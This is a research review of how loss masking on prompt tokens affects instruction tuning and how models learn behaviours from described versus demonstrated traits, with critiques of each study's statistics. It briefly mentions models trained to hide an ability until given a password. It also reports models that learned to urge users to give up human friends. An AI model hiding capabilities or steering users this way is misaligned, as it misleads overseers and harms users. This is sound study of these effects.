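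The evidence on memorisation partly agrees with that of Shi and colleagues. With prompt-loss weights from 0 to about 0.1, the models reproduced most of their training replies, with BLEU scores near 80, and they memorised less as the weight rose further. Small weights must therefore help in some way other than reducing memorisation. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that small weights kept the model's parameters closer to their pretrained values, and suggested that this preserved existing abilities.

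One study compared prompt loss with four standard ways of limiting overfitting. With Llama 2, the best prompt loss weight scored 0.894 on the study's main measure, and the best alternative scored 0.837. That measure rescales each benchmark so that the worst result is 0 and the best is 1, which makes a small difference on one benchmark count as much as a large difference on another. In a plain average of the scores, prompt loss got 0.537 and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, got 0.541, so the study's claim that other methods can't replace prompt loss depends on the rescaling.

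A larger problem with the short-reply data is that its prompts contain well-written answers from the original dataset. Huerta-Enochian and Ko made the data by reversing long-reply examples, so that the model reads an answer and has to guess the question. Giving those prompts weight in the loss trains the model to write such answers, much as ordinary instruction tuning would. This might explain why the judged long answers kept improving up to a prompt weight of 1, and the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of training on ordinary user questions.

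Follow-up runs on two other datasets, UltraFeedback and Dolly, avoid this problem because the researchers used both the original and reversed versions. The reversed versions gave the same curve as before. With the original versions, performance generally rose with the weight, but the relationship was weaker. The researchers used only one random seed, so some of the small differences could be due to chance.

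### Weighting prompts and replies separately

In these experiments reply tokens always had a weight of 1. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied both weights and called the method Weighted Instruction Tuning. For one example, with prompt x and reply y, their loss is

$$L = -\frac{\lambda_p \log p(x) + \lambda_r \log p(y \mid x)}{N}$$

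where λ_p is the weight on prompt tokens, λ_r is the weight on reply tokens, and N is the number of tokens whose weight isn't zero. Across a dataset, they add up the numerators and the token counts before dividing.

They tried six values from 0 to 1 for each weight, leaving out the case where both are 0. With five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three training sets, this produced 525 fine-tuned models. They averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and conversation.

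Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, completion-only loss was never the best of the 35 settings, and full-sequence loss, with both weights at 1, was the best once. On average, the best setting scored 6.55% higher than completion-only loss, in relative terms.

That average overstates what a developer should expect. The researchers chose the best of 35 settings using the same benchmark scores that they then reported, so even random variation between runs would have produced a gain. The gains were under 5% for nine combinations and between about 10% and 20% for the other six. The largest gain is probably too big for selection alone to explain. Mistral-7B trained on a cleaned version of Alpaca went from 53.24 to 64.02 with a prompt weight of 0.6 and a reply weight of 0.4.

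The loss formula divides by the number of tokens, whatever their weights, so lowering the reply weight while the prompt stays masked only scales down the whole loss. An optimiser such as Adam mostly cancels that kind of change. The five settings with a prompt weight of 0 are therefore nearly the same method, and the usual completion-only loss is one of them. For Mistral-7B trained on Tülu V2, the best setting was another of the five, which scored 64.69, compared with 63.69 for the usual version. That extra point can't have come from training on prompts, so differences of about a point elsewhere may not have either.

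The results for individual benchmarks also support masking more than the headline result suggests. The best setting masked the prompt (a prompt weight of 0) in 32 of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, and gave it some weight in the other 43. Only 5 of the 35 settings mask the prompt, so picking settings at random would have selected a masked one in about 11 combinations.

The best prompt weight depended on the benchmark. It averaged 0.48 on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model obeyed instructions, and 0.17 on a set of hard reasoning problems. Chatterjee and colleagues also trained some models on the prompts alone. Those trained on Tülu V2 prompts beat the original models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval, so learning to predict instructions seems to help a model follow them.

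After completion-only training on Tülu V2, which masks the prompts, the models also gave the prompts a lower probability than before fine-tuning. The probability of the replies hardly changed for two of the three model families examined. The researchers suspect that the drop in prompt probability weakens the models' understanding of instructions, but they did not test this directly.

Chatterjee and colleagues report that datasets with longer replies relative to prompts did better with a higher prompt weight, the reverse of what the 2024 studies found. But their evidence is a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.5 across three datasets, the lowest positive value possible with three untied points. This is too little evidence to overturn the earlier finding.

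The estimated benefit was smaller after a later stage of training, in which the researchers trained all 525 models further on pairs of better and worse answers. The gain over completion-only loss was 8.01% when they chose the best weights again after this stage, and 2.44% when they kept the weights they had already chosen.

### Maths in African languages

Training on prompts may help more when they are in a language the model barely knows. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 machine-written maths problems in nine languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Swahili. They trained one model with loss on the prompts and another with the prompts masked, then tested both on 250 school maths questions in each of seven languages.

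| Test language | Loss on prompts | Prompts masked |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 25.6 | 19.6 |
| Igbo | 22.0 | 23.6 |
| Hausa | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Swahili | 54.4 | 50.8 |
| Zulu | 24.0 | 21.6 |
| English | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| French | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Average | 39.4 | 38.7 |
| Average without English and French | 31.8 | 29.7 |

Ogundepo and colleagues suggest that the extra loss helped the model understand the African languages. This fits the results, since the gains are in African languages and scores fell in English and French, which were not in the training data. But more than half of the African gain comes from Yoruba, and scores in Igbo and Hausa fell slightly. With 250 questions per language, a gap of two points across five languages is about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The researchers also summed the loss over tokens instead of averaging it, so adding the prompts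 made the total loss larger and could have changed the size of the training steps.

### Newer results

In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026) directly compared training with and without loss on prompt tokens and got mixed results. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to play film characters whose biographies were in the prompt. They trained one version with loss on every token and another with loss only on the character's final line. A second model then read the generated dialogues and tried to pick each speaker's biography from three options.

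When the judge saw only the speaker's own lines, it was right 71.2% of the time for the model trained on everything and 67.2% for the masked model. When it could also read the other speaker's lines, both models scored 78.2%. The masked model copied slightly less from the speaker's own biography but slightly more from the other speaker's. A rare word from the speaker's own biography appeared in the speaker's lines in 2.7% of the masked model's dialogues, compared with 2.9% for the model trained on everything and 42.3% before any fine-tuning.

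Occhipinti and colleagues preferred the masked loss because it reduced several kinds of copying, but the differences are small and come from a single seed. The unmasked version trained on the character's earlier lines as well as the biographies, so it also had more examples of the character speaking.

In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt out of the loss and select which prompt tokens the model reads and which reply tokens it trains on. The statement "x = 3" in the prompt becomes useful, for example, if the reply tokens "x² = 9" are in the loss. Choosing the two sets together worked better than choosing them separately, by 0.34 percentage points on a maths benchmark when they kept 90% of the tokens and by 1.66 when they kept half. This shows that the value of context depends on what the model is trained to predict from it, but it neither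 confirms nor contradicts the studies of prompt loss.

### The advice to mask everything except the reply

Samuel Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, advises researchers to mask everything except the assistant's replies when they fine-tune on chats. He calls training on the whole transcript by far the most common mistake he sees in experimental alignment research. His main reason is that researchers usually want a model to learn to respond to users in a certain way, not to write the users' messages. He gives the example of a customer-service model that a friend trained on whole transcripts in 2021. During a demonstration for a potential customer, it made an inappropriate sexual comment that a user had once sent to it.

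Supporters of masking prompt tokens also give two practical reasons. Many research projects train only a small adapter, such as LoRA, and learning to predict text the researchers don't care about may use up its limited capacity. The same system prompt often appears in thousands of examples, so the model may memorise it and get worse, as models do after many passes over the same text. In experiments with models built to hide an ability until they receive a password, masking made it easier to teach this behaviour without disrupting other skills.

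The main objection is that training on a related side task often improves a model, which is why models are pretrained. Predicting what users write could be such a task. Marks replied that he was mainly thinking of research and would be mildly surprised if training on whole transcripts often caused strange behaviour in ordinary commercial models.

The benchmark studies support the objection for average performance. They are much less informative about Marks's own worry, because a benchmark that scores one reply at a time would rarely catch a model imitating its users. The inoculation experiments by Grant and colleagues, described earlier, are closer to the research he has in mind. When the loss also covered the repeated prompt, their model learned much less of a trait that the prompt didn't mention, which is a large unintended effect for a researcher trying to measure how a trained behaviour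 spreads.

Marks's advice is sensible for teaching a behaviour, but it has a drawback when the prompt contains the information under study, because the model is then never trained to produce that information.

### Whether models absorb facts from their prompts

None of the comparisons of prompt loss tested the models on facts that had appeared only in their training prompts. Knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU mostly test what a model learned in pretraining. After training on prompts, a model could score higher on all of these benchmarks and still fail to name the language Pangolin uses, even if hundreds of those prompts had included it. The film biographies don't show whether models learn such facts from training prompts, because the biographies were also in the prompt during the test.

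Testing whether a model has absorbed information means removing that information and then asking the model for it. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, using completion-only loss throughout. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to classify customers' questions to a bank. Sixty-four of the training examples, repeated a set number of times, included an invented customer name and a four-digit code. The reply always contained the code, but the prompt either showed it or had "[redacted]" in its place.

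At test time the researchers hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. They converted the rank r of the correct code into a score called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 r$$

Exposure is 13.29 if the correct code ranks first and about 1 if it ranks in the middle of the list, as a typical code would for a model that had learned nothing. Median exposure reached 13.29 by 16 repetitions when the training prompts did not show the code, but was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions when they did.

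The models trained with visible codes had learned to copy whatever code was in the prompt, even when the researchers substituted a different one. The replies and the mask were the same in both conditions, so a fact can appear in the prompt and in the trained reply dozens of times and leave almost no memory. This is the same effect as when a system prompt accounts for a German reply, but with a fact instead of a behaviour.

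In a similar experiment, a model that read images had to type codes of letters and digits. At least for up to 16 repetitions, the model remembered a code best when the training image hid it, less well when the image showed it in binary, and least well when the image showed it in plain view. The harder it was to work out the code from the input, the more the model had to memorise.

Schwarzschild and colleagues did not repeat the test with loss on the prompts. In theory, that should make a large difference. The model would be trained to predict a code shown in the prompt from the customer's name and the other text before it, much as it is when the prompt omits the code. It should then remember the code, although it might recall it more easily when continuing a user's message than when answering as the assistant. A fair test would also have to control when each fact appears in training. In an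 experiment with a smaller model, moving eight repetitions from the first fifth of training to the last raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80.

Even less research has looked at facts that appear in the prompt but not in the reply. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that no earlier work had systematically isolated the memorisation of personal details that appear only in the input and are irrelevant to the task. The paper is about privacy, but one can also ask whether a model memorises a description in a system prompt when the reply doesn't repeat it.

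Some studies test whether models learn new facts, but change the loss along with the text. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) computes the loss on every token of documents, but only on the answers in question-and-answer pairs. It also uses a lower learning rate for the pairs, because each batch contains fewer tokens. This is reasonable for teaching a model facts, but a difference between the two kinds of text could come from the text itself, the loss or the learning rate.

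*MathShikkha* (2026), a study of maths in Bangla, avoids part of this problem. It compares training on answers alone with training on written reasoning followed by the answer, and masks the prompt in both cases. It explains that using full-sequence loss for one and reply-only loss for the other would confound the type of training with the mask. However, a reply with reasoning has many more trained tokens than a bare answer, so using the same masking rule does not equalise the amount of training.

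## Which tokens were trained in the experiments on descriptions and demonstrations?

None of the main experiments on descriptions and demonstrations varied the loss mask, and only two research groups clearly report which tokens they trained. The mask is still unlikely to explain most of the findings, because it was the same on both sides of most of the central comparisons, and in one it probably favoured the kind of text that turned out to matter less. A bigger problem is that hardly any of these experiments taught the same behaviour through both descriptions and demonstrations, so few compare the two directly.

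### Loss on every token of both kinds of text

Berglund and colleagues gave each of seven fictional chatbots a task. Besides Pangolin, one gives a country's calling code, one replies with the opposite of an adjective, one answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest", one judges whether a text is positive or negative, one picks out a name, and one answers questions incorrectly. The training data described these tasks but contained no examples of them. At test time the prompt named a chatbot and gave it an input, and the model scored a point if it responded as that chatbot would.

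OpenAI's fine-tuning service let the researchers split each GPT-3 training text into a prompt and a completion, but they report putting every document, including the demonstrations, entirely in the completion. Every token therefore counted towards the loss. They trained LLaMA models with a standard library's default settings and don't mention a mask, so every token probably counted in those runs too.

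Computing the loss on every token of a description was not enough to produce the behaviour. The largest GPT-3 model scored 2% before fine-tuning and at most 6% after training on 300 identical copies of each description, a difference the researchers attribute to noise in the scoring. It scored 17% after training on 300 paraphrases of each description instead. The loss mask was the same in both cases, so the gain must have come from the varied wording.

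One likely reason is that the model soon memorises identical copies, which then produce almost no gradient. Paraphrases keep presenting the fact in new contexts and sometimes in a new order, as in "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", which puts the language before the name.

Adding demonstrations of three other chatbots, whose tasks were not in the test, also helped. With 50 demonstrations for each of the three, accuracy rose from 17% to about 37%. Without paraphrases, accuracy stayed at the baseline even with the demonstrations.

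These demonstrations also contained descriptions. Each told the model which chatbot it was, then gave a user's question, a line of "thinking" such as "I am Oryx, so I must respond in French", and the reply in French. Because the loss covered every token, the model learned to write the rule as well as to follow it. The extra 20 points could have come from the examples, the stated rules, or the combination.

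Results also varied widely between tasks. After training on paraphrases and demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model always produced the fixed sentence, gave the right opposite 70% of the time and gave the right calling code 60% of the time, but it never answered in German as Pangolin. In a harder test, the prompt identified each chatbot only indirectly, for instance by the company that made it. The best average score was 9%, yet with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German on most inputs. Testing with a single prompt can therefore badly underestimate what a model has learned from a description.

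Given enough paraphrases, even the smallest models could recall the descriptions when asked, as one would expect from full-sequence loss. They were worse at acting on the descriptions.

A weak effect can still become important if later training rewards the behaviour. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of LLaMA-7B on almost the same data, but only one version's data included the descriptions of Pangolin. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely, to train both versions to write film reviews as Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 more for being in German. After 500 training steps, the version trained on the descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time, while the other version never earned the bonus. Presumably the descriptions only had to make German likely enough to appear in an occasional review,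 which the reward then reinforced.

### Descriptions that conflict with demonstrations

Meinke and Evans tested what happens when descriptions and demonstrations conflict. In their first experiment, they used 24 demonstrations to train Llama-2 7B Chat to refuse questions about body parts and answer questions about everyday objects. Refusals began with "Sorry" and answers with "Sure". The researchers left four body parts and four objects out of the demonstrations and wrote descriptions for these. Half of the descriptions stated that the assistant should answer questions about the item, and half that it should refuse, so some contradicted the pattern in the demonstrations.

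Each description was the completion of an empty prompt, so all its tokens could count toward the loss whether or not the researchers masked prompts. Meinke and Evans don't say whether the questions in the demonstrations also counted toward the loss.

They measured the influence of a description by its direction-adjusted effect (DAE):

$$\text{DAE} = s\left(\log\frac{p_M(\text{Sure})}{p_M(\text{Sorry})} - \log\frac{p_D(\text{Sure})}{p_D(\text{Sorry})}\right)$$

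Here p_D is the probability from a model trained only on demonstrations, and p_M is the probability from a model trained on both demonstrations and descriptions. Both refer to the first word of the reply. The sign s is +1 if the assistant should answer according to the description and −1 if it should refuse. The measure is the change in the log-odds of answering, counted as positive when it is in the described direction. If the descriptions had no effect, the measure would be 0.

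Across 20 training runs, the mean effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.36. Meinke and Evans compare this to the probability of "Sure" rising from 1% to 3%. By the formula, 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a probability of exactly 1% to only 1.8%, so their 3% may reflect rounding. Either way, the effect is small, since moving from 1% to even odds would take 4.6 nats.

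The demonstrations had much more influence. Models trained on them alone chose between "Sure" and "Sorry" according to the pattern 95% of the time, even for items they had not seen. Their median probability of "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts.

The mask alone can't explain why the descriptions had less influence, because the format allowed loss on every token of them. The amount of training text is not a promising explanation either, since GPT-4 wrote 200 phrasings for each of the two instructions and the set contained only 24 demonstrations. Even if masking the questions strengthened the demonstrations by concentrating their loss on the replies, the descriptions had the same advantage, because they had no prompt to dilute their loss.

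A more likely explanation is that the demonstrations resembled the test more closely. They trained the model to produce "Sure" or "Sorry" immediately after a question in a chat, which is where the researchers measured the effect. The descriptions trained it to produce sentences about what chatbots should do. To affect the score, that training had to carry over to a different format and different words.

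Meinke and Evans ran a second experiment to test whether descriptions matter more in larger models. Each of 300 demonstrations had a prompt such as "Teacher from Spain:" and a short profile that began with "Male" or "Female". In one version, about 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and about 80% of those from African countries were women. The descriptions, which again had empty prompts, stated that nearly all teachers in a held-out country were men, or that nearly all were women. The table gives the mean effect in nats.

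| Model | Descriptions of held-out countries | Same, plus descriptions that agree with the demonstrations | Descriptions without "male" or "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.4 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 1.46 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.37 |

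Suppose the demonstrations imply that 20% of a country's teachers are women, and a description implies that about 90% are. A model would have to shift by 3.6 nats to match the description fully. The largest GPT-3 model's shift of 0.52 nats would raise the probability from 20% to about 30%, and the smaller Llama model's shift of 1.46 nats would raise it to about 52%.

The gap between the GPT-3 and Llama-2 results is hard to interpret, partly because the masks may have differed. OpenAI's default prompt loss weight of 0.01 probably applied to GPT-3, since Meinke and Evans don't mention changing it. They trained the Llama models themselves and don't report a prompt loss weight for them.

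The last column of the table concerns which words the model was trained to produce. The test measured the probability of "Male" and "Female", and many of the original descriptions contained those words near the country's name, so training could raise their probability even if the model did not understand the sentence. When the researchers used only words such as "men" and "women", the effect in the largest GPT-3 model fell from 0.52 to 0.35, so about two-thirds of it did not depend on training on the exact words in the test. In another variant, the descriptions named only large cities in each country, and the effect on the country was still 0.22.

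In a similar experiment on weather reports, describing a month as sunny or rainy shifted GPT-3's predictions by 0.34 nats. But descriptions of particular years made no measurable difference when the demonstrations alternated between mostly sunny and mostly rainy years.

Later work has found larger effects when descriptions specify something that the demonstrations leave open, as in the cheese example from Li and colleagues. Meinke and Evans tested a harder case, because many of their descriptions had to counteract a pattern that the demonstrations had already taught.

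### Descriptions from reliable and unreliable sources

A description may have more influence if other training data confirm it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) studied this with question-answer pairs and definitions, only some of which agreed with the pairs. According to Meinke and Evans's summary, Pythia models absorbed declarative information more strongly when it seemed more likely to be true.

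The later accounts of this work don't mention which tokens were included in the loss. A definition has no obvious prompt, so full-sequence and completion-only loss would probably be the same for it, but they could differ substantially for a question-answer pair. This matters less for the main comparison, which is between more and less reliable definitions, because masking could not have given the reliable ones an advantage if both kinds had the same format.

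Berglund and colleagues ran a related test in which every token contributed to the loss. They described 60 chatbots, each in two conflicting ways, and attributed one description to "TechNews" and the other to "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, they added an unattributed statement that matched one of the two descriptions. They then asked GPT-3 about the remaining 20. When the added statements matched TechNews for 75% of the 40 chatbots, the model gave the TechNews description for the remaining 20 chatbots 92% of the time. When the statements matched each source half the time, it gave the TechNews description 60% of the time.

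The two sources had the same format and the same mask, so the model must have used their track records. But the confirming statements were also descriptions, and the model only had to recall a task, not perform it. The experiment therefore shows how one description can affect trust in another, and is only weak evidence about demonstrations.

Meinke and Evans tested the same idea with behaviour. In the teacher experiment, adding accurate descriptions of countries that were in the demonstrations increased the effect in all six models. In the medical experiment, the effect fell from 0.58 to 0.42 nats, a difference well within the margin of error. If confirmation makes descriptions more influential, it does not do so consistently.

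### Reading a dataset compared with training on it

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with placing the same dataset in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged. When the dataset is in the prompt, the model reads every token but isn't trained on any of them. The researchers don't report a loss mask for fine-tuning.

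Overall, the model generalised better from text in its prompt than from fine-tuning. One test used the invented celebrities from the research on the reversal curse and asked the model to choose which of four names matched a description. With the training set in its prompt, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, which is worse than guessing.

The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because of which words it had learned to predict, and where. In training, the names of one group of celebrities always came before the description, while some sentences about another group put the name last. The model always favored names that had appeared in that final position, even when they belonged to other people. Full-sequence loss would have trained both groups of names, but only the second group as continuations of a description. Later results from Coda-Forno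 and colleagues support this explanation.

Fine-tuning did better on a larger dataset of interlinked facts about invented categories, written as short articles. The model answered some reversed questions correctly, perhaps because it could work out the answers from related facts. Putting the text in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning, except when training gave only a single fact about a category, in which case neither method did well. When the researchers added rephrasings and inferences that a language model had generated from the original documents to the training data, fine-tuning matched or beat the prompt on many of the tests.

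Splitting these enlarged documents into single sentences, each a separate training example, improved the results further. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that splitting stops one statement of a fact from explaining away another in the same document. It removes no words from the training set. Without the added rephrasings, the documents had less repetition to explain away, and splitting sometimes made the results worse.

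They also tried a cumulative split, in which each example contains one more sentence than the last. The effect of this split depends on the loss mask, which they did not report. With full-sequence loss, splitting a ten-sentence document this way would train the first sentence ten times and the last sentence once. With loss only on the newest sentence, the model would make the same trained predictions as on the original document.

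A smaller, preliminary experiment is closer to learning from demonstrations. The model had to learn an invented operation on mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on differentiation, from input-output examples. With few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them, but fine-tuning improved with more examples.

With eight examples, fine-tuning also improved when each answer began with a sentence naming the types of function involved, but not when that sentence came after the answer. Both versions contained the same words, so training on the whole response would have included the same words in each. The order mattered because a model that writes the sentence first can use it to work out the answer. Lampinen and colleagues think most of the benefit may arise this way at test time, which would differ from learning a rule from a description and later applying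 it unprompted.

### Descriptions written as assistant replies

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) put descriptions inside the chat format, which most of the comparisons so far did not do. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on questions and answers about three chatbots: Pangolin, Albatross (which gives wrong yes-or-no answers) and a new one called Axolotl (which uses words beginning with vowels). Each chatbot had 300 question-answer pairs, none of which demonstrated its behaviour.

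The researchers don't say which tokens they masked, but they used OpenAI's service, which probably trained the model on the answers and masked the questions. The study is unusual because its descriptions and its later demonstrations had the same wrapper and probably the same masking rule.

Masking the questions would not have removed the information. In one example, the user asks which chatbot suits people who want replies in German, and the assistant answers that they should talk to Pangolin, which only replies in German. The question makes "German" easy to predict in the answer, but the model has to recall "Pangolin". This trains it to recall the name from the behaviour, which the test also required.

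In the test, the researchers put examples of a chatbot's behaviour in the prompt and asked the model for its name. With no examples, the trained GPT-4o already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. After one or more German replies, it did so at least 84% of the time. Examples of the other two chatbots' behaviour did not lead it to give their names, and GPT-4o mini failed with all three. At least one training question about Axolotl also went from behaviour to name, so the direction of training can't fully explain the difference. Replying in German may be a much clearer clue than using many words that begin with vowels.

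A second experiment tested whether descriptions make a behaviour easier to teach. The researchers trained GPT-4o on replies with a gradually increasing share of words beginning with vowels, over seven rounds of 50 examples each. A model that had first learned the descriptions reached a share of 50% after four rounds, while an ordinary GPT-4o needed all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

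Both models trained on the same replies, so neither the demonstrations nor their mask can explain the faster learning. But the ordinary model had no earlier fine-tuning, and the descriptions had also made the other model's answers shorter. A better control would have trained first on 900 question-answer pairs about something else. Without that control, some of the difference could come from the earlier fine-tuning rather than from what the descriptions stated.

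An earlier version of the study, *Cross-context abduction*, raises the possibility that training on "Pangolin" and "German" together brings the two words closer in the model's internal representations, where "German" is already close to German text. The model could then link Pangolin to German replies by association, without reasoning from a stated rule. Meinke and Evans's tests with the key words removed suggest that association doesn't fully explain the results in their setting, but nobody ran similar tests in this study.

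### Documents first, then behaviour

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, combines the two kinds of training and reports the mask for each. The researchers first trained models on documents about a fictional character with two traits. One such character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. The researchers then trained the models on chats that showed only one of the traits and tested for the other.

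For the documents, they computed loss on all of the text and updated all of the model's parameters. They mixed each character's 1,000 documents, which totalled 440,000 to 480,000 words, with an equal amount of ordinary web text. For the chats, they computed loss only on the assistant's replies and used LoRA. The two stages also differed in content, wrapper and learning rate.

With three characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of replies after both stages, but never after either stage alone. A model trained on the Ducky documents, and then only on duck-style explanations of science, began telling users to let their friendships go.

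The mask used for the chats can't explain this, because the models trained only on chats had the same mask and never showed the second trait. Further training in general isn't the cause either. When Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen in the second stage on a similar but different trait, such as a love of cats instead of owls, the second trait appeared in at most 10% of replies, compared with 49% to 93% when they used the trait from the documents.

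A system prompt could replace training in the second stage. After Qwen was trained on the documents, a system prompt that asked for one trait brought out the other in about half of its replies (56%, 47% and 45% for the three characters). No demonstration tokens entered the loss in this case. In earlier experiments, by contrast, a GPT-3 model that had learned about a chatbot often failed to imitate it even when the prompt gave its name. The newer models learned from documents in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and stories, so better models and richer training text could both have contributed to the improvement.

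The effect could also extend to a third trait. Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents that linked the second trait to the third. Training on the first trait then brought out the third in 64% to 100% of replies, although no document described the first and third together.

When Hahm and colleagues reversed the second stage and trained the model to discourage friendships, it did not start explaining science like a duck. With the other two characters, the reversed training did bring out the first trait, in at least 97% of replies. The researchers suggest that the advice on friendships, written in ordinary prose, taught the model a competing style. If so, demonstrations can suppress a described trait when their trained tokens are inconsistent with it.

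The experiment's documents were not purely declarative, since the character was the hero of the stories and could have been shown speaking. Berglund and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand to exclude such examples. The error bars in the main results reflect repeated sampling of replies, not repeated training, so it's unclear how much the percentages would vary between training runs.

The study also doesn't show whether full-sequence loss on documents was necessary, because no condition put the same descriptions in assistant replies or trained on the documents with part of the text masked. The GPT-4o results suggest that descriptions in replies can also prepare a model to learn a behaviour, but that study measured how fast the model learned a described trait, not whether a second trait appeared with it.

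### The masks in each study

The table separates masks that the researchers reported from those that one can only infer.

| Study | Trained tokens in descriptions | Trained tokens in demonstrations | Wrapper | Evidence for the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues, GPT-3 | All | All | Raw text for both | Reported |
| Berglund and colleagues, LLaMA | Probably all | Probably all | Raw text for both | Inferred from default settings |
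| Meinke and Evans, Llama-2 | All | Replies; prompts unknown | Empty prompt for descriptions; chat or short text prompt for demonstrations | Inferred from the data format |
| Meinke and Evans, GPT-3 | All | Replies; prompts probably at a weight of 0.01 | Empty prompt for descriptions; short text prompt for demonstrations | Inferred from the data format and OpenAI's default |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | Definitions and question-answer pairs | Unknown |
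| Lampinen and colleagues, fine-tuning | Unknown | Unknown | Statements and articles; pairs of expressions | Not reported |
| Lampinen and colleagues, dataset in the prompt | None | None | Prompt | No training takes place |
| Imran and colleagues | Assistant's answers | None in the naming test; assistant's replies in the vowel training | Chat for both | Inferred from OpenAI's service |
| Hahm and colleagues | All | Assistant's replies | Raw text for documents; chat for demonstrations | Reported |

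## How much of the reported advantage of documents comes from training on more text?

Training on more text probably explains part of the reported advantage of documents, but nobody has measured how much. In one study of compassion for animals, the document model trained on up to 27 times as many tokens as the chat model. Most of that difference came from the length of the documents, and only a little from the loss mask.

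### Teaching a model compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested whether documents or chats were better at making a model consider animal welfare. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, on about 2,500 documents and another on about 2,500 question-answer pairs.

A language model wrote the documents from templates. They included policy memos, research abstracts and news articles in which attention to animal welfare led to better results. None contained an instruction to care about animals, but many repeated the claim that empathy for other species develops by itself in AI systems that are trained to be helpful, harmless and honest.

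For the chats, one AI played a user asking about an animal chosen at random, and another gave a compassionate answer. In one example, the user asks whether yaks on organic farms are more likely to suffer "brutal and inhumane treatment" because nobody inspects the farms, and the assistant agrees that they can be.

The test, ANIMA, has 26 questions about new situations. In one, a city wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park, and a good answer considers the harm to the foxes and suggests ways to limit it. Another language model graded each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria applied, and the score is the average. Each model answered every question 30 times.

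Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both models on ordinary instruction data that had nothing to do with animals, and tested them again.

| Unrelated training samples | Document model | Chat model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

The gap was still statistically significant after 2,500 samples, but not after 5,000. It closed because the document model's score fell by about 25 points and the chat model's rose by 11. Training on unrelated chats is very unlikely to have taught the chat model compassion for animals, so the score must also depend on how a model answers questions in general.

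Answer length may explain part of the original 36-point gap. Answers score higher on ANIMA when they raise several considerations, and the chat model was trained on replies that averaged only 74 tokens. If it learned to answer briefly, part of the gap would come from that brevity lowering its score rather than from a benefit of the documents. Comparing the lengths of the two models' answers would be an easy way to check this.

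### Where the factor of 27 comes from

Brazilek and Tidmarsh computed loss on every token of the documents, but only on the assistant's replies in the chats. By their count, they computed loss on about 0.19 million tokens relevant to compassion for the chat model and 5.12 million for the document model, 27 times as many. They therefore describe the experiment as a comparison of "full training pipelines", not of data structure alone. In their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum (2026), they call the chat training "equivalent", but also list token exposure, format and content as confounds.

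The figure of 5.12 million may be too high. It is exactly 2,500 times 2,048, and 2,048 tokens is a common limit on the length of a training text, so the count may assume that every document reached that limit. Elsewhere in the paper, the two datasets contain about 3 million and 188,000 tokens, a ratio of about 16.

Loss masking accounts for little of either ratio. The question about yaks has 36 words, or roughly 40 tokens. If that is typical, computing loss on the questions too would raise the average chat from 74 trained tokens to about 114, and the ratio would fall from 27 to about 18. The rest of the difference comes from the documents' length.

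The two datasets also differed in format and content. The documents were raw text about the benefits of animal welfare and the character of AI systems, while the chats used a chat template and showed an assistant discussing how people treat particular animals. The documents also resembled one another more closely than the chats did and repeated more phrases, partly by design.

The wording of the questions could have weakened the chat training too. When a question already mentions brutal treatment, a sympathetic answer is easy to predict, so the model has less to learn from the answer. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested this by rewriting the questions in neutral language and keeping the answers. The document model still led by 7 points. They don't say whether they measured this lead before or after the unrelated training, so it's unclear whether neutral questions narrowed the gap.

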